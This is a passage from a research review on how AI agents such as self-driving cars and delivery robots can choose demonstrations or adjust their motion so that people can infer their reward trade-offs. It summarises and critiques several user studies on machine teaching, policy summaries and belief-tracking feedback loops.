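An observer can eliminate a candidate if the distance between the two trajectories exceeds a threshold $\tau$, or reweight it by multiplying its probability by $\exp(-\lambda \times \text{distance})$. With reweighting, a bad match makes the candidate improbable but never rules it out completely.

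The measures of distance can give different results. Suppose the car has just merged behind, with the same delay and closeness as before. Under candidate weights of −1 per second of delay and −1.9 per unit of closeness, merging ahead would score −5.7 and merging behind −5.9.

| Measure of distance | How it works | Verdict on this candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | How much worse the observed trajectory scores than the best one, under the candidate's weights | Close match: the difference is only 0.2 |
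| Physical closeness | Average gap between the car's positions on the two trajectories | Poor match: the paths lie on opposite sides of the other car |
| Strategy | Zero if both trajectories use the same manoeuvre, infinite if not | No match: the manoeuvres differ |

With the strategy measure, the observer treats all merges behind the other car alike, including those that nearly touch its bumper. The distance under this measure is always zero or infinite, so elimination and reweighting give the same result, which leaves five distinct models. Reweighting by reward gives the same formula as inference about an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, although here the agent is flawless and the observer is imprecise.

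Huang and colleagues did not fit $\tau$ and $\lambda$ to data from people. They assumed that people learn from several examples, rather than from one or none. For each model, they tried powers of ten from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{5}$ and kept the value that led the algorithm to show the largest number of different examples, as long as the examples after the first raised the probability of the right weights by at least 0.1.

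### Teaching people how a car drives

The simulated motorway had three lanes and one other car. The autonomous car always started in the middle lane at the same speed, while its goal and the other car's position and speed varied. Three types of situation made the car reveal a trade-off:

- When it had to merge next to the other car, it could go ahead or fall in behind.
- When the other car was in front, it could overtake or stay behind.
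- When the other car was tailgating it, it could change lanes or speed up.

In the remaining situations, the two cars did not affect each other. The reward function had five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, changes from the starting speed, turning, and distance from the goal. Huang and colleagues chose weights for a car that was not especially cautious.

The first tests used simulated observers, one for each model. As expected, each learned best from the examples chosen for it. The exact observer learned the weights from every sequence, even a random sequence, from which the approximate observers learned very little. Examples chosen with physical closeness in mind worked well for most of them, which is useful when a designer doesn't know how people reason.

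For the test with people, Huang and colleagues recruited 191 participants online and kept the 161 who could say afterwards what the car's two possible goals were. Each participant saw the examples chosen for one observer model, either the exact one or one of the five approximate ones. Participants then saw six new situations, two of each revealing type, with the car using a different strategy in each of the two. For each situation, they picked the car's trajectory from four options, two for each strategy, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their scores combined accuracy with confidence.

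Examples based on physical closeness led to the highest scores and examples based on reward to the lowest, though the differences among the three measures were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Elimination and reweighting did about equally well. The best model eliminated candidates by physical closeness, and participants taught with it scored higher than those taught with the exact model (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models barely improved on the exact one, even though they showed more examples. Across the groups, the number of examples had almost no correlation with scores (0.03).

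People can learn something even from an agent that isn't trying to teach, so Huang and colleagues also compared their teaching examples with ordinary driving. They recruited 33 more people, kept 28, and showed them the car in eight random situations. To avoid an unusually good or bad draw, they generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one of middling informativeness. The best approximate model led to higher scores than this sequence, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.23). Participants taught with the exact model appeared to do worse than those who saw random driving, which suggests that choosing examples for the wrong kind of observer may be worse than showing random ones.

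### Showing every strategy

Huang and colleagues then looked at which test questions people got wrong. Participants did well when they had seen an example of the strategy the car used in the test. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen no situation of that type. Participants who had watched the car merge ahead of another car expected it always to do so.

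To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the examples that showed the right strategy for a test question. If there were none, they counted the examples of the opposite strategy as a negative number. This count had a correlation of 0.83 with scores, which is probably an overestimate because they devised the count after noticing the pattern in the same data.

Huang and colleagues also changed the algorithm to add examples of any missing strategies once no further example would noticeably raise the probability of the true weights. They showed 63 new recruits, of whom they kept 53, either this improved sequence or one random situation for each strategy. The improved sequence led to higher scores than the original random driving (p = 0.049), but random examples of every strategy did not reliably do so (p = 0.159). They conclude that an agent needs both coverage of the strategies and a good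 model of the observer.

The statistics are weaker than that conclusion suggests. Huang and colleagues picked the best approximate model because it scored highest with these participants, then used the same scores to show that it beat the exact model. With five models to choose from, the probability that at least one would differ this much from the exact model by chance could be as high as 12.5%, rather than 2.5%. They also made several comparisons, and correcting for just the four described here would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which none of the four results would meet. They acknowledge the problem of multiple comparisons but do not correct for it.

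Huang and colleagues report that coverage improved scores overall with p = 0.07, but the test statistic they print, F(1,107) = 1.82, corresponds to p ≈ 0.18. The test questions also favoured coverage, because there was one for each of the six strategies that mattered and the improved sequence included an example of each. All the results come from one car with one set of weights.

Even so, the advice to show every strategy is more convincing than the ranking of observer models. It also fits the delivery robot example, where detours set a lower limit on the penalty for mud and crossings set an upper one. An observer who can't measure trajectories exactly needs to see both to find where the robot switches between detouring and crossing.

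### Leaving no trade-off untaught

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum, aims at completeness. Their algorithm looks for the fewest demonstrations that reveal as much about the weights as a full description of what the agent would do everywhere. It works in five steps:

1. Calculate the agent's best action in every situation.
2. Write down the inequalities that the weights must satisfy for all these actions to be optimal. Together they define the behaviour equivalence class of the whole policy.
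3. Remove every inequality that follows from the others.
4. For each possible starting point, work out which of the remaining inequalities a demonstration from there would reveal.
5. Choose the demonstration that reveals the most, then the one that adds the most new inequalities, and continue until none are missing.

Step 5 is an instance of set cover, the standard computer science problem of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. An older method chose demonstrations that shrank the volume of the region of possible weights, but it can stop too early. Suppose a robot has two equally good routes and demonstrates both. The observer learns that their scores are exactly equal, which reduces the region to a flat one with no volume. The older method then stops, although the region may still contain many different trade-offs.

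Brown and Niekum compared the set-cover method with an older one on 20 random grids with eight features. The older method, at its most thorough setting, chose about 8 examples on average and took nearly three hours. A program that learned from those examples picked a wrong action in 19% of situations. The set-cover method chose about 17 examples in under a second, and the learner picked a wrong action in 0.7% of situations.

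They incorrectly state that the greedy algorithm comes within a factor of $1 - 1/e$ of the smallest possible number of demonstrations. That factor normally describes how much a fixed number of demonstrations can cover. The standard guarantee for covering every inequality is looser and weakens as the list grows. With 20 inequalities, the greedy algorithm could need up to 3.6 times as many demonstrations as necessary.

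A learner who knows that somebody chose the examples can infer even more. If the delivery robot demonstrates a two-action detour when it could have demonstrated an eight-action one, the learner can infer that the robot probably wouldn't have taken the longer detour. Brown and Niekum built a version of IRL that favours weights under which the demonstrations look both optimal and well chosen. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary IRL did.

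Even the most thorough teaching in a single environment can leave trade-offs unresolved. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore extended set-cover teaching to several environments. Their algorithm first chooses the environments that together reveal the most inequalities, then chooses examples within them. They tested it on small grids, some with lava to avoid, and held back ten of every fifty environments for the test. In these unseen environments, the learner's regret was zero on the plain grids and close to zero on the lava grids. Spreading the same number of examples evenly over the environments left clearly more regret. When the examples were demonstrations, the algorithm used only about four to six environments on average.

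Larian and colleagues also tested demonstrations against other kinds of teaching, such as comparisons, in which the teacher shows two trajectories and marks the better one. With only five examples, demonstrations narrowed the weights most, because each demonstration beats every alternative from the same starting point and so gives many inequalities. With unlimited examples, comparisons narrowed them more, because a comparison can rank two trajectories that the agent would never choose. If the delivery robot has a short, clean route, an observer who watches it learns little about how it weighs mud against distance. The robot could still reveal this trade-off by ranking two worse routes, one with a mud tile and one with four extra steps. The study was about people teaching machines, but the same inequalities apply when a machine teaches a person.

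All these learners were programs that applied the inequalities without error. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) adapted set-cover teaching to people. They found that participants did better when the method favoured simple demonstrations and ones that made patterns easy to spot. In later work on counterfactuals, Lee and colleagues report that their first attempt to raise the difficulty of demonstrations in stages brought no significant gains.

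### Showing the moments that matter most to the agent

A designer can also choose demonstrations without any model of the observer. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare their approach to the highlight videos that sports scouts use. Their algorithm looks for situations in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the agent:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then continues as usual. The importance $I(s)$ is the difference in $Q$ between the best and worst actions in $s$. A car's choice at its motorway exit is important because missing the exit means a long detour, but its choice at a city junction is unimportant if the next turning is just as good.

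As the agent runs in simulation, the algorithm saves the most important situations to a summary, each with the moments just before and after it. These situations often resemble one another, so Amir and Amir also made a version that favours variety. It compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

They tested the summaries on three programs that had trained on Ms. Pac-Man for different lengths of time and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two programs, each made of five short clips, and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better program were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled people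 because the best program took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with the varied version. Variety helped most with the two weakest programs, which were the hardest pair to tell apart.

Participants' confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. In the first experiment, people comparing the middle player with the best one chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

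These results are firmer than those from the driving study, but participants judged which player was better, whereas preference legibility is about which trade-offs an agent makes. A choice that matters a great deal to an agent can reveal very little about its trade-offs. Suppose the delivery robot can cross one mud tile or take a detour of 20 extra actions. Crossing is better by 17 points, so the choice is important, but it shows only that a mud tile is no worse than 20 actions. On the map with three mud tiles and an eight-action detour, the options differ by one point. HIGHLIGHTS would rank that choice far lower, although it sets a much tighter limit on the penalty for mud. Near-ties like this reveal most about trade-offs, and a summary of important moments tends to leave them out.

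*I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a related problem with comparing agents. If two agents consider the same situations important, such as escaping from danger, and act alike in them, their summaries look similar even if the agents differ widely in ability. A cautious car and an aggressive one would likewise look alike in a summary full of emergency stops.

Amir and Amir point out further limits. The algorithm relies on the agent's own estimates, so if the agent is badly trained, the algorithm may miss the moments that matter. The measure also depends on the worst available action, which may be one that no agent would realistically take. Unless viewers know how often each situation occurs, they may give a rare event too much weight. HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard baseline, for instance in the user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

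### Do people infer preferences or copy actions?

Every observer model so far assumes that people infer weights and then plan with them. Imitation is simpler: the observer finds the most similar situation they have seen and expects the agent to do the same again, which requires no idea of what the agent prefers. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested which method people use and whether it matters for the choice of examples.

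Lage and colleagues used two methods to choose examples. For observers who infer rewards, they used set-cover teaching. For imitators, who copy what the agent did in similar cases, they picked the examples that most reduced mistakes in all the other situations. Simulated observers nearly always predicted best from examples chosen for their own way of reasoning. On the questions later put to people, simulated observers got 67 to 100% right with matching examples and 11 to 33% with the other kind.

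The 147 participants each worked on one of two tasks. In one, an agent moved across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which it liked and some of which it avoided. In the other, an agent chose HIV treatments using six measurements, which participants saw as bar charts with the medical names disguised. Each participant saw one set of examples and predicted the agent's action in nine new situations.

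| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who described imitation | 78% | 15% |
| Participants who described inferring rewards | One person | 27% |
| Accuracy with examples for imitators | 45% | 38% |
| Accuracy with examples for reward inference | 33% | 37% |
| Accuracy from guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the HIV task, most people compared the shapes or heights of the bars, and examples chosen for imitators helped them significantly. This makes sense because a reward function is useful for prediction only if the observer can work out what each action leads to. That is easy for a step to the left on a grid, but few people know how a drug will change six blood measurements.

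On the grid, the choice of examples made no difference overall, but accuracy varied with how people said they reasoned. The 20 participants who described inferring rewards got 66% right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitation. Lage and colleagues did not assign people to a way of reasoning, so the first group may have been better at the task or more attentive. More than half of the participants gave descriptions too vague to classify. Some participants also used features that neither model included. For example, they thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said only the colours mattered.

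Imitation would explain the mistake Huang and colleagues' participants made. Someone who predicts by copying similar cases, and has only seen the car merge ahead, will predict merging ahead every time. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may instead guess the manoeuvre first and then choose the most likely trajectory of that kind. On either account, people need to see each strategy at least once, so coverage is a sensible precaution when the designer doesn't know how observers reason.

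A more recent test suggests that people often use inference when the task is a simple grid. Narayan asked 25 participants to explain their predictions about two grid robots. Fifteen mostly wrote about features and how heavily they counted against the robot, and only two mostly referred back to earlier examples. Of the other eight, seven restated the task or described how confused or confident they felt, and one gave answers that fitted none of these categories.

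Narayan mainly asked whether people learn more if they also see what the agent would not do. Some participants saw a wrong trajectory, explained the mistake and corrected it. The wrong trajectories were the most common errors from an earlier study, so each one addressed a belief that observers had held. A second group made and explained their own predictions, and a control group only made predictions. All 39 participants took a test straight afterwards, and 30 took another a day or so later.

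The three groups did not differ significantly in correct routes or regret on either test. Both groups that wrote explanations got slightly more routes right in the later test than in the first, while the control group got fewer. Narayan takes this as a sign that explanations and wrong examples help people remember, but the differences in improvement were not significant either (p = 0.59 for correct routes and 0.23 for regret). With 8 to 12 people per group in the later test, the study could have detected only a large benefit.

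## Does it help to adapt demonstrations to what the observer already believes?

An observer learns from a demonstration when it differs from what they expected. When the delivery robot goes two steps out of its way to avoid mud, someone who thought it was indifferent to mud learns a lot, but someone who already thought a mud tile was as bad as three steps learns nothing. Set-cover teaching gives the demonstration the same value for both people. Lee and colleagues wanted to choose demonstrations based on what the observer believes at the time.

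### The alternatives people have in mind

To measure how informative a demonstration is, a program has to compare it with counterfactuals, the other routes the robot could have taken. Standard IRL generates these by substituting each alternative action at each point on the robot's route and assuming that the robot behaves optimally from then on. This is efficient, because routes with several changes often add no new inequality to constrain the reward weights. But it can produce routes that no set of weights would explain, such as one in Lee and colleagues' examples where the robot steers round mud at first and drives through it later.

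People are unlikely to check a route action by action. Lee and colleagues argue that people think of only a few alternatives, each of which would make sense for some robot. Someone who thinks mud is terrible expects the robot to go all the way round it. A program that generates alternatives by changing only single actions may miss that route and so undervalue a demonstration that would surprise this person. It may also overvalue a demonstration by counting alternatives nobody would think of.

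Their method generates alternatives from beliefs instead:

1. Start with all the weights the observer might believe in. In the experiment, these were all the weights under which extra actions count against the robot.
2. Draw a sample of weights from this set.
3. For every available map and every sampled belief, calculate the route that an observer with that belief would expect.
4. Wherever the expected route differs from the robot's real one, write down the inequality that makes the real route score at least as high.
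5. Show the demonstration whose inequalities shrink the set of possible beliefs most.
6. Remove the beliefs that this demonstration contradicts, draw a new sample, and repeat until no demonstration adds anything.

Suppose an observer has seen the two-action detour, which narrows the circle of possible weights to about 27 degrees. The program samples four beliefs, in which a mud tile is as bad as 2.5, 3.5, 5 or 8 extra actions.

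| Next map | What the robot does | Beliefs that predict something else | Degrees left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mud tile, two-action detour | Takes the detour | None | 27 |
| One mud tile, four-action detour | Crosses the mud | 5 and 8 | 13 |
| One mud tile, 12-action detour | Crosses the mud | None | 27 |
| Three mud tiles, eight-action detour | Takes the detour | 2.5 | 21 |

The program picks the second map. A demonstration on the third would rule out the possibility that the robot weighs mud as heavily as 20 actions, but nobody in the sample believes that, so the program gives that demonstration no value.

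### Better on hard maps, worse on easy ones

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 216 people and kept the data from 212. Each participant learned three tasks from five to seven demonstrations per task, then drew the robot's route on six new maps per task. Two groups saw demonstrations chosen by the new method, and two saw demonstrations chosen with single-action alternatives. In each pair, one group saw the features gradually, for instance mud and steps first, then recharging and steps, and finally all three together. In theory, all four groups had received the same information by the end. The table gives the share of correct routes.

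| Alternatives used to choose demonstrations | Features introduced | Easy maps | Hard maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single changed actions | All at once | 91% | 39% |
| Single changed actions | Gradually | 88% | 35% |
| Sampled beliefs | All at once | 75% | 42% |
| Sampled beliefs | Gradually | 91% | 45% |

Neither change made a significant difference overall. Choosing demonstrations by sampled beliefs lowered scores on easy maps from 90% to 83% and raised them on hard maps from 37% to 44%, though the gain on hard maps was barely significant (p = 0.048). Participants also rated these demonstrations as taking more effort to learn from and replayed them slightly more often.

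Introducing features gradually had no effect on average, but the loss on easy maps came entirely from the group that saw belief-based demonstrations with all the features at once. Gradual introduction may therefore help when demonstrations are surprising, even if it does nothing for more ordinary ones.

Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, later analysed the tasks separately and found both effects in only one. In that task, the robot can make a detour to pick up a skateboard, after which each step carries a smaller penalty. Whether the detour is worthwhile depends on the distance to the skateboard and the distance from there to the goal. Belief-based demonstrations raised scores on the hard maps from 27% to 49% and lowered them on the easy maps from 77% to 59%.

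Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations differed too much from what people expected. Another possible explanation, Lee adds, is that participants simply imitated what they remembered. The demonstrations relevant to hard maps came last, so imitation would have helped participants do better on those maps without understanding the weights any better.

### When more information teaches less

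A 2021 study by Lee and colleagues had already given reason to doubt that the most informative demonstrations teach people best. Its 54 participants saw two or three demonstrations per task. One group saw the set-cover demonstrations, which reveal the most to a perfect reasoner, and the other two groups saw demonstrations of medium or low informativeness. The set-cover group got 61% of the test maps right, compared with 65% and 67% for the others. These differences could be chance, but participants tended to rate the most informative demonstrations as the least informative (a correlation of −0.28).

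Lee and colleagues tested with another 108 people whether it helps to build up to the hardest demonstrations in stages. Some participants saw five demonstrations in order of increasing informativeness, some saw them in reverse, and some saw only highly informative ones. The order made almost no difference. The three groups scored about the same overall, although the last group did better than the first on hard maps (46% against 34%, p = 0.05). People again did best on tests that resembled their demonstrations, as they would if they were imitating.

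Simplicity had a clearer effect. Half of the 108 participants saw maps with little clutter, each similar to the one before, so that a single added mud patch might explain why the robot changed its route. The other half saw cluttered maps that differed from one another. The first group got 45% of the hard maps right and the second group 31% (p < 0.001), with no significant difference on easier maps. Yet participants found the simple, similar maps more puzzling. They could not replay earlier demonstrations, and one person thought the robot had behaved differently at the same distance from its goal. A designer who relies on similarity should probably let people see similar maps side by side.

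The 2021 study also introduced a way to predict how hard a test map will be. A map is easier if many different weights lead to the robot's route, because an observer can be quite wrong about the weights and still predict the route. The measure worked well, with participants getting 89% of the easy maps right, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones.

The 2022 version takes the observer's beliefs into account by measuring what share of the weights the observer might believe in would lead to the right route. Of the four beliefs in the example above, two lead to the right route on the map with one mud tile and a four-action detour, and three do on the map with three mud tiles, so the first map is the harder test. This measure separated easy maps from hard ones about as well as the old one had. The two studies used partly different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign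 that modelling beliefs improved the measure. The model was also the same for every participant. It assumed that they had all learned which features were good and which were bad.

### Following one person's beliefs

A fixed sequence of demonstrations stays the same even if someone misunderstands an early one. Lee and colleagues therefore added tests in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* and used the answers to update a model of each person's beliefs.

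The model is a particle filter, a large collection of guesses about what the person believes. Each guess is one possible set of reward weights and has a plausibility $p$. A demonstration gives an inequality, as before, and the program updates every guess:

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}} \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mu\cdot x \ge 0 \\ e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot x} & \text{if } \mu\cdot x < 0 \end{cases}$$

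Here $x$, the guess, and $\mu$ are both arrows of length 1, and $\mu$ points straight into the region where the inequality holds. Their dot product is positive if the guess satisfies the inequality and falls to −1 for the guess that violates it most. The constant $\kappa$, which Lee and colleagues set to 2, determines how much they assume a person learns from one demonstration.

If we ignore the recharge station, the guess that mud is as bad as three actions satisfies the inequality from the robot's two-action detour and keeps its full plausibility. The guess that mud is only as bad as one action keeps 53% of its plausibility, and the guess that the robot is indifferent to mud keeps 17%. Strict inequalities would have eliminated both of these guesses. The program also replaces implausible guesses with new ones close to the plausible ones, whereas Huang and colleagues' method only adjusted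 the probabilities of guesses on a fixed list, which had to include the right answer from the start.

Teaching proceeds in lessons, each about a few related limits, such as the lower and upper limits on how bad mud is. After the demonstrations comes a test on a map that looks different and contains distractions. Suppose the robot would go two steps out of its way on this map, but the participant draws a route through the mud. This is a realistic mistake. Narayan examined wrong answers from Lee and colleagues' participants and found that, on one map, most of them implied that mud was less bad than two actions. The program responds as follows:

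1. It shows the participant's route next to the correct one.
2. It compares the two routes to identify the limit the participant missed, which is that mud is at least as bad as two actions.
3. It updates the guesses. The wrong answer fits a belief that mud is less bad than two actions, so guesses above two lose plausibility. If all guesses were equally plausible at the start, the guess of one action goes from 53% to 70% as plausible as the guess of three.
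4. It picks 25 widely spaced guesses, works out what a person with each belief would expect, and chooses an uncluttered demonstration that conveys the missed limit.
5. It tests the same limit on another cluttered map.
6. If the participant answers correctly, the next lesson begins. If not, the program continues with tests and feedback, but no more demonstrations, until they get one right.

A model of strict inequalities would fail at the third step, because the demonstrations imply that the participant believes mud is at least as bad as two actions, and the answer implies the opposite. The particle filter can use both pieces of evidence. If an answer contradicts nearly all the guesses, the program draws new ones from the beliefs that fit the answer.

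### Does the loop improve predictions?

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and kept 204, with 68 in each of three groups. One group saw only demonstrations, one also took tests and received feedback, and one went through the full loop with remedial demonstrations and tests. All participants learned the delivery and skateboard tasks. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same for each group, 11 for delivery and 22 for skateboard, so the full loop's better results were not simply due to longer teaching.

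Mean regret was 0.42 with demonstrations only, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the full loop. Only the difference between the first and last groups was significant (p = 0.027). When Lee scored the answers as right or wrong, no differences were significant, so the full loop seems to have made people's mistakes smaller without clearly making them rarer.

Most of the gain came in the skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33, while in the delivery task it fell from 0.21 to 0.16. On Lee and colleagues' scale for the weights, each wasted step adds 0.21 to regret in the delivery task and 0.72 in the skateboard task if the robot is on foot. The full loop therefore saved about a quarter of a step per map in the delivery task and 0.4 of a step in the skateboard task. This is a modest gain for a passenger, but the maps had no more than 24 squares, which left little room for large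 errors.

Participants were not randomly assigned between the full-loop group and the others, because Lee ran the full-loop group first to find out how many demonstrations and tests the others should get. A more important weakness is that no group received remedial demonstrations chosen without the particle filter. The study supports testing people and correcting their mistakes, but any remedial teaching might have worked as well as teaching based on a model of their beliefs.

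There is also some reason to doubt that the model describes what people believe. After each task, Lee asked participants to guess the weights. Nearly half got a sign wrong, for instance by thinking the robot seeks something it avoids. Even in the full-loop group, 28 of 68 made this mistake in the delivery task. Evidently, many people who could predict the robot fairly well did not have accurate weights in mind.

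### Feeling that you understand

The full loop improved people's predictions but not their confidence that they understood the robot. Before the final tests, participants rated their understanding of its strategy from 1 to 5, and the three groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.41). In the skateboard task, the group that saw only demonstrations gave the highest average rating, 3.59, but made the worst predictions. Participants who took tests without remedial teaching found that task harder than those who took no tests. Several said they wanted more demonstrations, which suggests that people get frustrated when they discover a gap in their understanding and get little help closing it.

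Lee found a much wider gap in a follow-up with 204 people. One group received the robot's reward weights as numbers and a bar chart, which stayed visible during the tests. Another received the weights and the full loop. Lee compared both with a full-loop group that was probably the one from the earlier study, since the averages match exactly.

| Teaching | Regret, delivery | Regret, skateboard | Rating, delivery | Rating, skateboard |
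|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.21 | 0.62 | 3.81 | 3.59 |
| With tests and feedback | 0.16 | 0.41 | 3.88 | 3.15 |
| Full loop | 0.16 | 0.33 | 4.02 | 3.29 |
| Weights only | 0.25 | 1.07 | 4.15 | 4.28 |
| Weights and full loop | 0.12 | 0.32 | 4.35 | 4.03 |

People who received only the weights had enough information to work out the robot's route. They felt they understood it better than the full-loop group did (4.21 against 3.65 across both tasks), but their regret was nearly three times as high (0.66 against 0.24). Adding the weights to the full loop raised ratings of understanding to 4.19 but did not significantly improve predictions. Lack of practice may explain part of the difference, since the weights-only group went straight from reading the weights to the tests.

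Lee notes that an earlier study by Sanneman and Shah found the opposite, with people doing best when told the weights. However, that study compared the weights with a HIGHLIGHTS summary, which tends to leave out the near-ties that reveal trade-offs. Telling people the weights may well work better than showing them uninformative demonstrations but worse than showing them well-chosen ones.

Ratings do carry some information, since all the groups that saw demonstrations gave lower ratings for the skateboard task, where they found learning harder. But if a manufacturer chose a teaching method by asking passengers how well they understood the car, it would pick the list of weights, the method that left people least able to predict the car. Lee also points out that learners who feel they understand may stop too early. A passenger who reads that a car puts five times as much weight on closeness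 as on delay may see no need to watch it merge, and may find out only on the motorway that they can't tell when it will brake. Asking passengers a few test questions would reveal the problem sooner.

### Newer methods

Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein propose another way to build beliefs into the choice of demonstrations, in a paper published by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025) in *ToM4AI 2025*, a collection of workshop papers. Their agent plans its demonstration as a task in its own right, with a separate reward for each action:

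$$R_E(s,a) = \frac{P(a\mid s,R^*)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(a\mid s,R_i)}$$

$R^*$ is the agent's real reward function, and $R_1$ to $R_n$ are samples of what the observer may currently believe it to be. An action scores high if it is likely under the real reward function but unlikely under the sampled ones.

Suppose the observer thinks mud is equally likely to be as bad as three actions or six, and the true figure is three. The robot sometimes makes mistakes, with $\beta = 1$ as before. On the map with the four-action detour, crossing the mud is 73% likely under the real rewards and about 43% likely under the observer's beliefs, so it scores 1.7. Taking the two-action detour on the other map scores only 0.85, because the observer already expects it.

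But the formula can lead the agent to demonstrate what is usually a mistake. On the map with the two-action detour, the robot would cross the mud only 27% of the time, but the observer would expect it to cross just 14% of the time. Crossing therefore scores 1.9, and the agent would demonstrate it. An observer who reasons exactly as the model assumes would still learn that mud is probably as bad as three actions rather than six, but a person might conclude that the robot hardly minds mud. Choudhury and colleagues report that a simulated observer made better inferences, and they leave tests with people for later.

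Other recent methods have been tried on people, but they don't track each person's beliefs. Narayan used the particle filter to prepare one fixed sequence of demonstrations for everyone, and adding wrong examples to the sequence brought no significant benefit. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) addressed many users' belief that an agent must have improved after they corrected it.

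Participants corrected an agent in a grid world over five rounds. After each round, the program replaced the agent with whichever one in a set of trained agents best matched the corrections so far. The replacement could be better or worse than the old agent. One group was only told about the update, while the others saw the two agents side by side on the same map as before, on a random map, or on the map where the agents' scores differed most. Seeing the map with the largest difference made people significantly better at detecting whether the update had helped or harmed, and less inclined to assume that it had helped.

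Solomon and colleagues asked which agent performed better, and that is easier to see than a change in trade-offs. If an update made a car slightly less cautious, it might score almost the same on every road, so the owner would need to see the few merges where the old and new versions choose differently. All these methods also address one observer at a time, so they don't show how to choose demonstrations for a group whose members start with different beliefs.

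## How can an agent show caution or aggressiveness while it works?

A self-driving car taking someone to the airport can't choose the traffic it meets, as a designer staging demonstrations could, but it can choose how to drive. If it leaves a wider gap than it needs to, the passenger can see more easily that it is cautious, but the journey takes longer. The designer therefore has to decide how much delay to accept to help the passenger understand the car's behaviour.

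### Adding the observer's belief to the plan

The simplest method adds a term to the score that the agent maximises:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; R(\xi; w^*) + \lambda\, P(w^* \mid \xi)$$

Here $R(\xi; w^*)$ is the usual reward for the task under the agent's true weights, and $P(w^* \mid \xi)$ is the probability the observer assigns to those weights after watching $\xi$. The coefficient $\lambda$ is the number of points the agent would give up to raise that probability from 0 to 1.

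The cautious car loses 1 point per second of delay and 5 per unit of closeness, while an aggressive car loses only 1 per unit of closeness. The car can now drop further back, as well as merge ahead of the other car or just behind it. The passenger initially thinks the car is equally likely to be cautious or aggressive, and expects either type to make occasional mistakes, with $\beta = 1$.

| Manoeuvre | Delay | Closeness | Cautious car's score | Passenger's belief that the car is cautious |
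|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | 0 s | 3 | −15 | 0.2% |
| Merge just behind | 4 s | 1 | −9 | 84% |
| Drop further back | 7 s | 0.5 | −9.5 | 97% |

Merging just behind is best for the task. Dropping further back scores half a point lower but makes the passenger about 13 percentage points more confident that the car is cautious, so the car drops back if $\lambda$ is above 3.7. At that value, the designer treats complete certainty as worth 3.7 seconds of delay. If the passenger is already 95% sure that the car is cautious, dropping back adds less than one percentage point, and $\lambda$ would have to be nearly 60. A car that tracks its passenger's beliefs should therefore go back to driving normally once the passenger understands that it is cautious.

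*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) uses a sum of this kind for the reverse problem, in which a car gives up some reward to learn what the human drivers around it are like. For robots that communicate their own weights, the overview gives only the second term, which amounts to an infinitely large $\lambda$. A car that used only this term would drive poorly. Both types of car give delay the same weight, so only closeness distinguishes them. Once the other car is far enough away for closeness to be zero, waiting ten minutes conveys caution exactly as well as waiting ten seconds under the formula, but a real passenger would take the longer wait for a breakdown.

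Somebody also has to choose $\lambda$, since the formula doesn't determine it. Dragan treats the explicit term as a stopgap. Clarity is valuable because people act on their beliefs, for example by leaving the steering wheel alone, so an agent that could predict those reactions would need no separate reward for being clear. The difficulty is the amount of computation this requires. But signals sometimes emerge without the extra term. One of the cars in the overview scored higher if a human driver went first at a four-way stop, so it started to back up, which showed the human that it was safe to go.

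The overview also describes the car from Huang and colleagues' driving study, which reveals that it puts efficiency above safety. The car doesn't have to depart from its best trajectory to show this, because in the chosen situation that trajectory merges closely in front of another car. An aggressive car on a real journey will often reveal itself in the same way. In the example above, an aggressive car that merges ahead because that suits it best leaves the passenger more than 99% sure of its type, so only the cautious car has a reason to exaggerate.

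Some movements that look aggressive are meant to gather information. Dragan describes cars that nudge towards a neighbouring lane or inch into a junction to find out whether another driver is paying attention, since attentive drivers brake and distracted ones carry on. The other driver may well conclude that the car is pushy.

### Speed and pauses

An agent that can't change its path can still change its timing. Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, studied a robot arm that carried a cup from a table to a handover point. They kept the path the same and varied the overall speed (slow or fast), the pattern of speeding up and slowing down (five versions) and whether the arm paused on the way, which gave 20 timings.

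The researchers began with open questions to avoid suggesting answers. Sixty-one people each watched eight of the timings, described the robot and guessed what was in the cup. Many called the motion smooth, natural, jerky or mechanical. Others described the robot as careful, deliberate or hesitant. "Careful", "cautious" and "deliberate" were among the 15 most common words for slow motion but not for fast motion.

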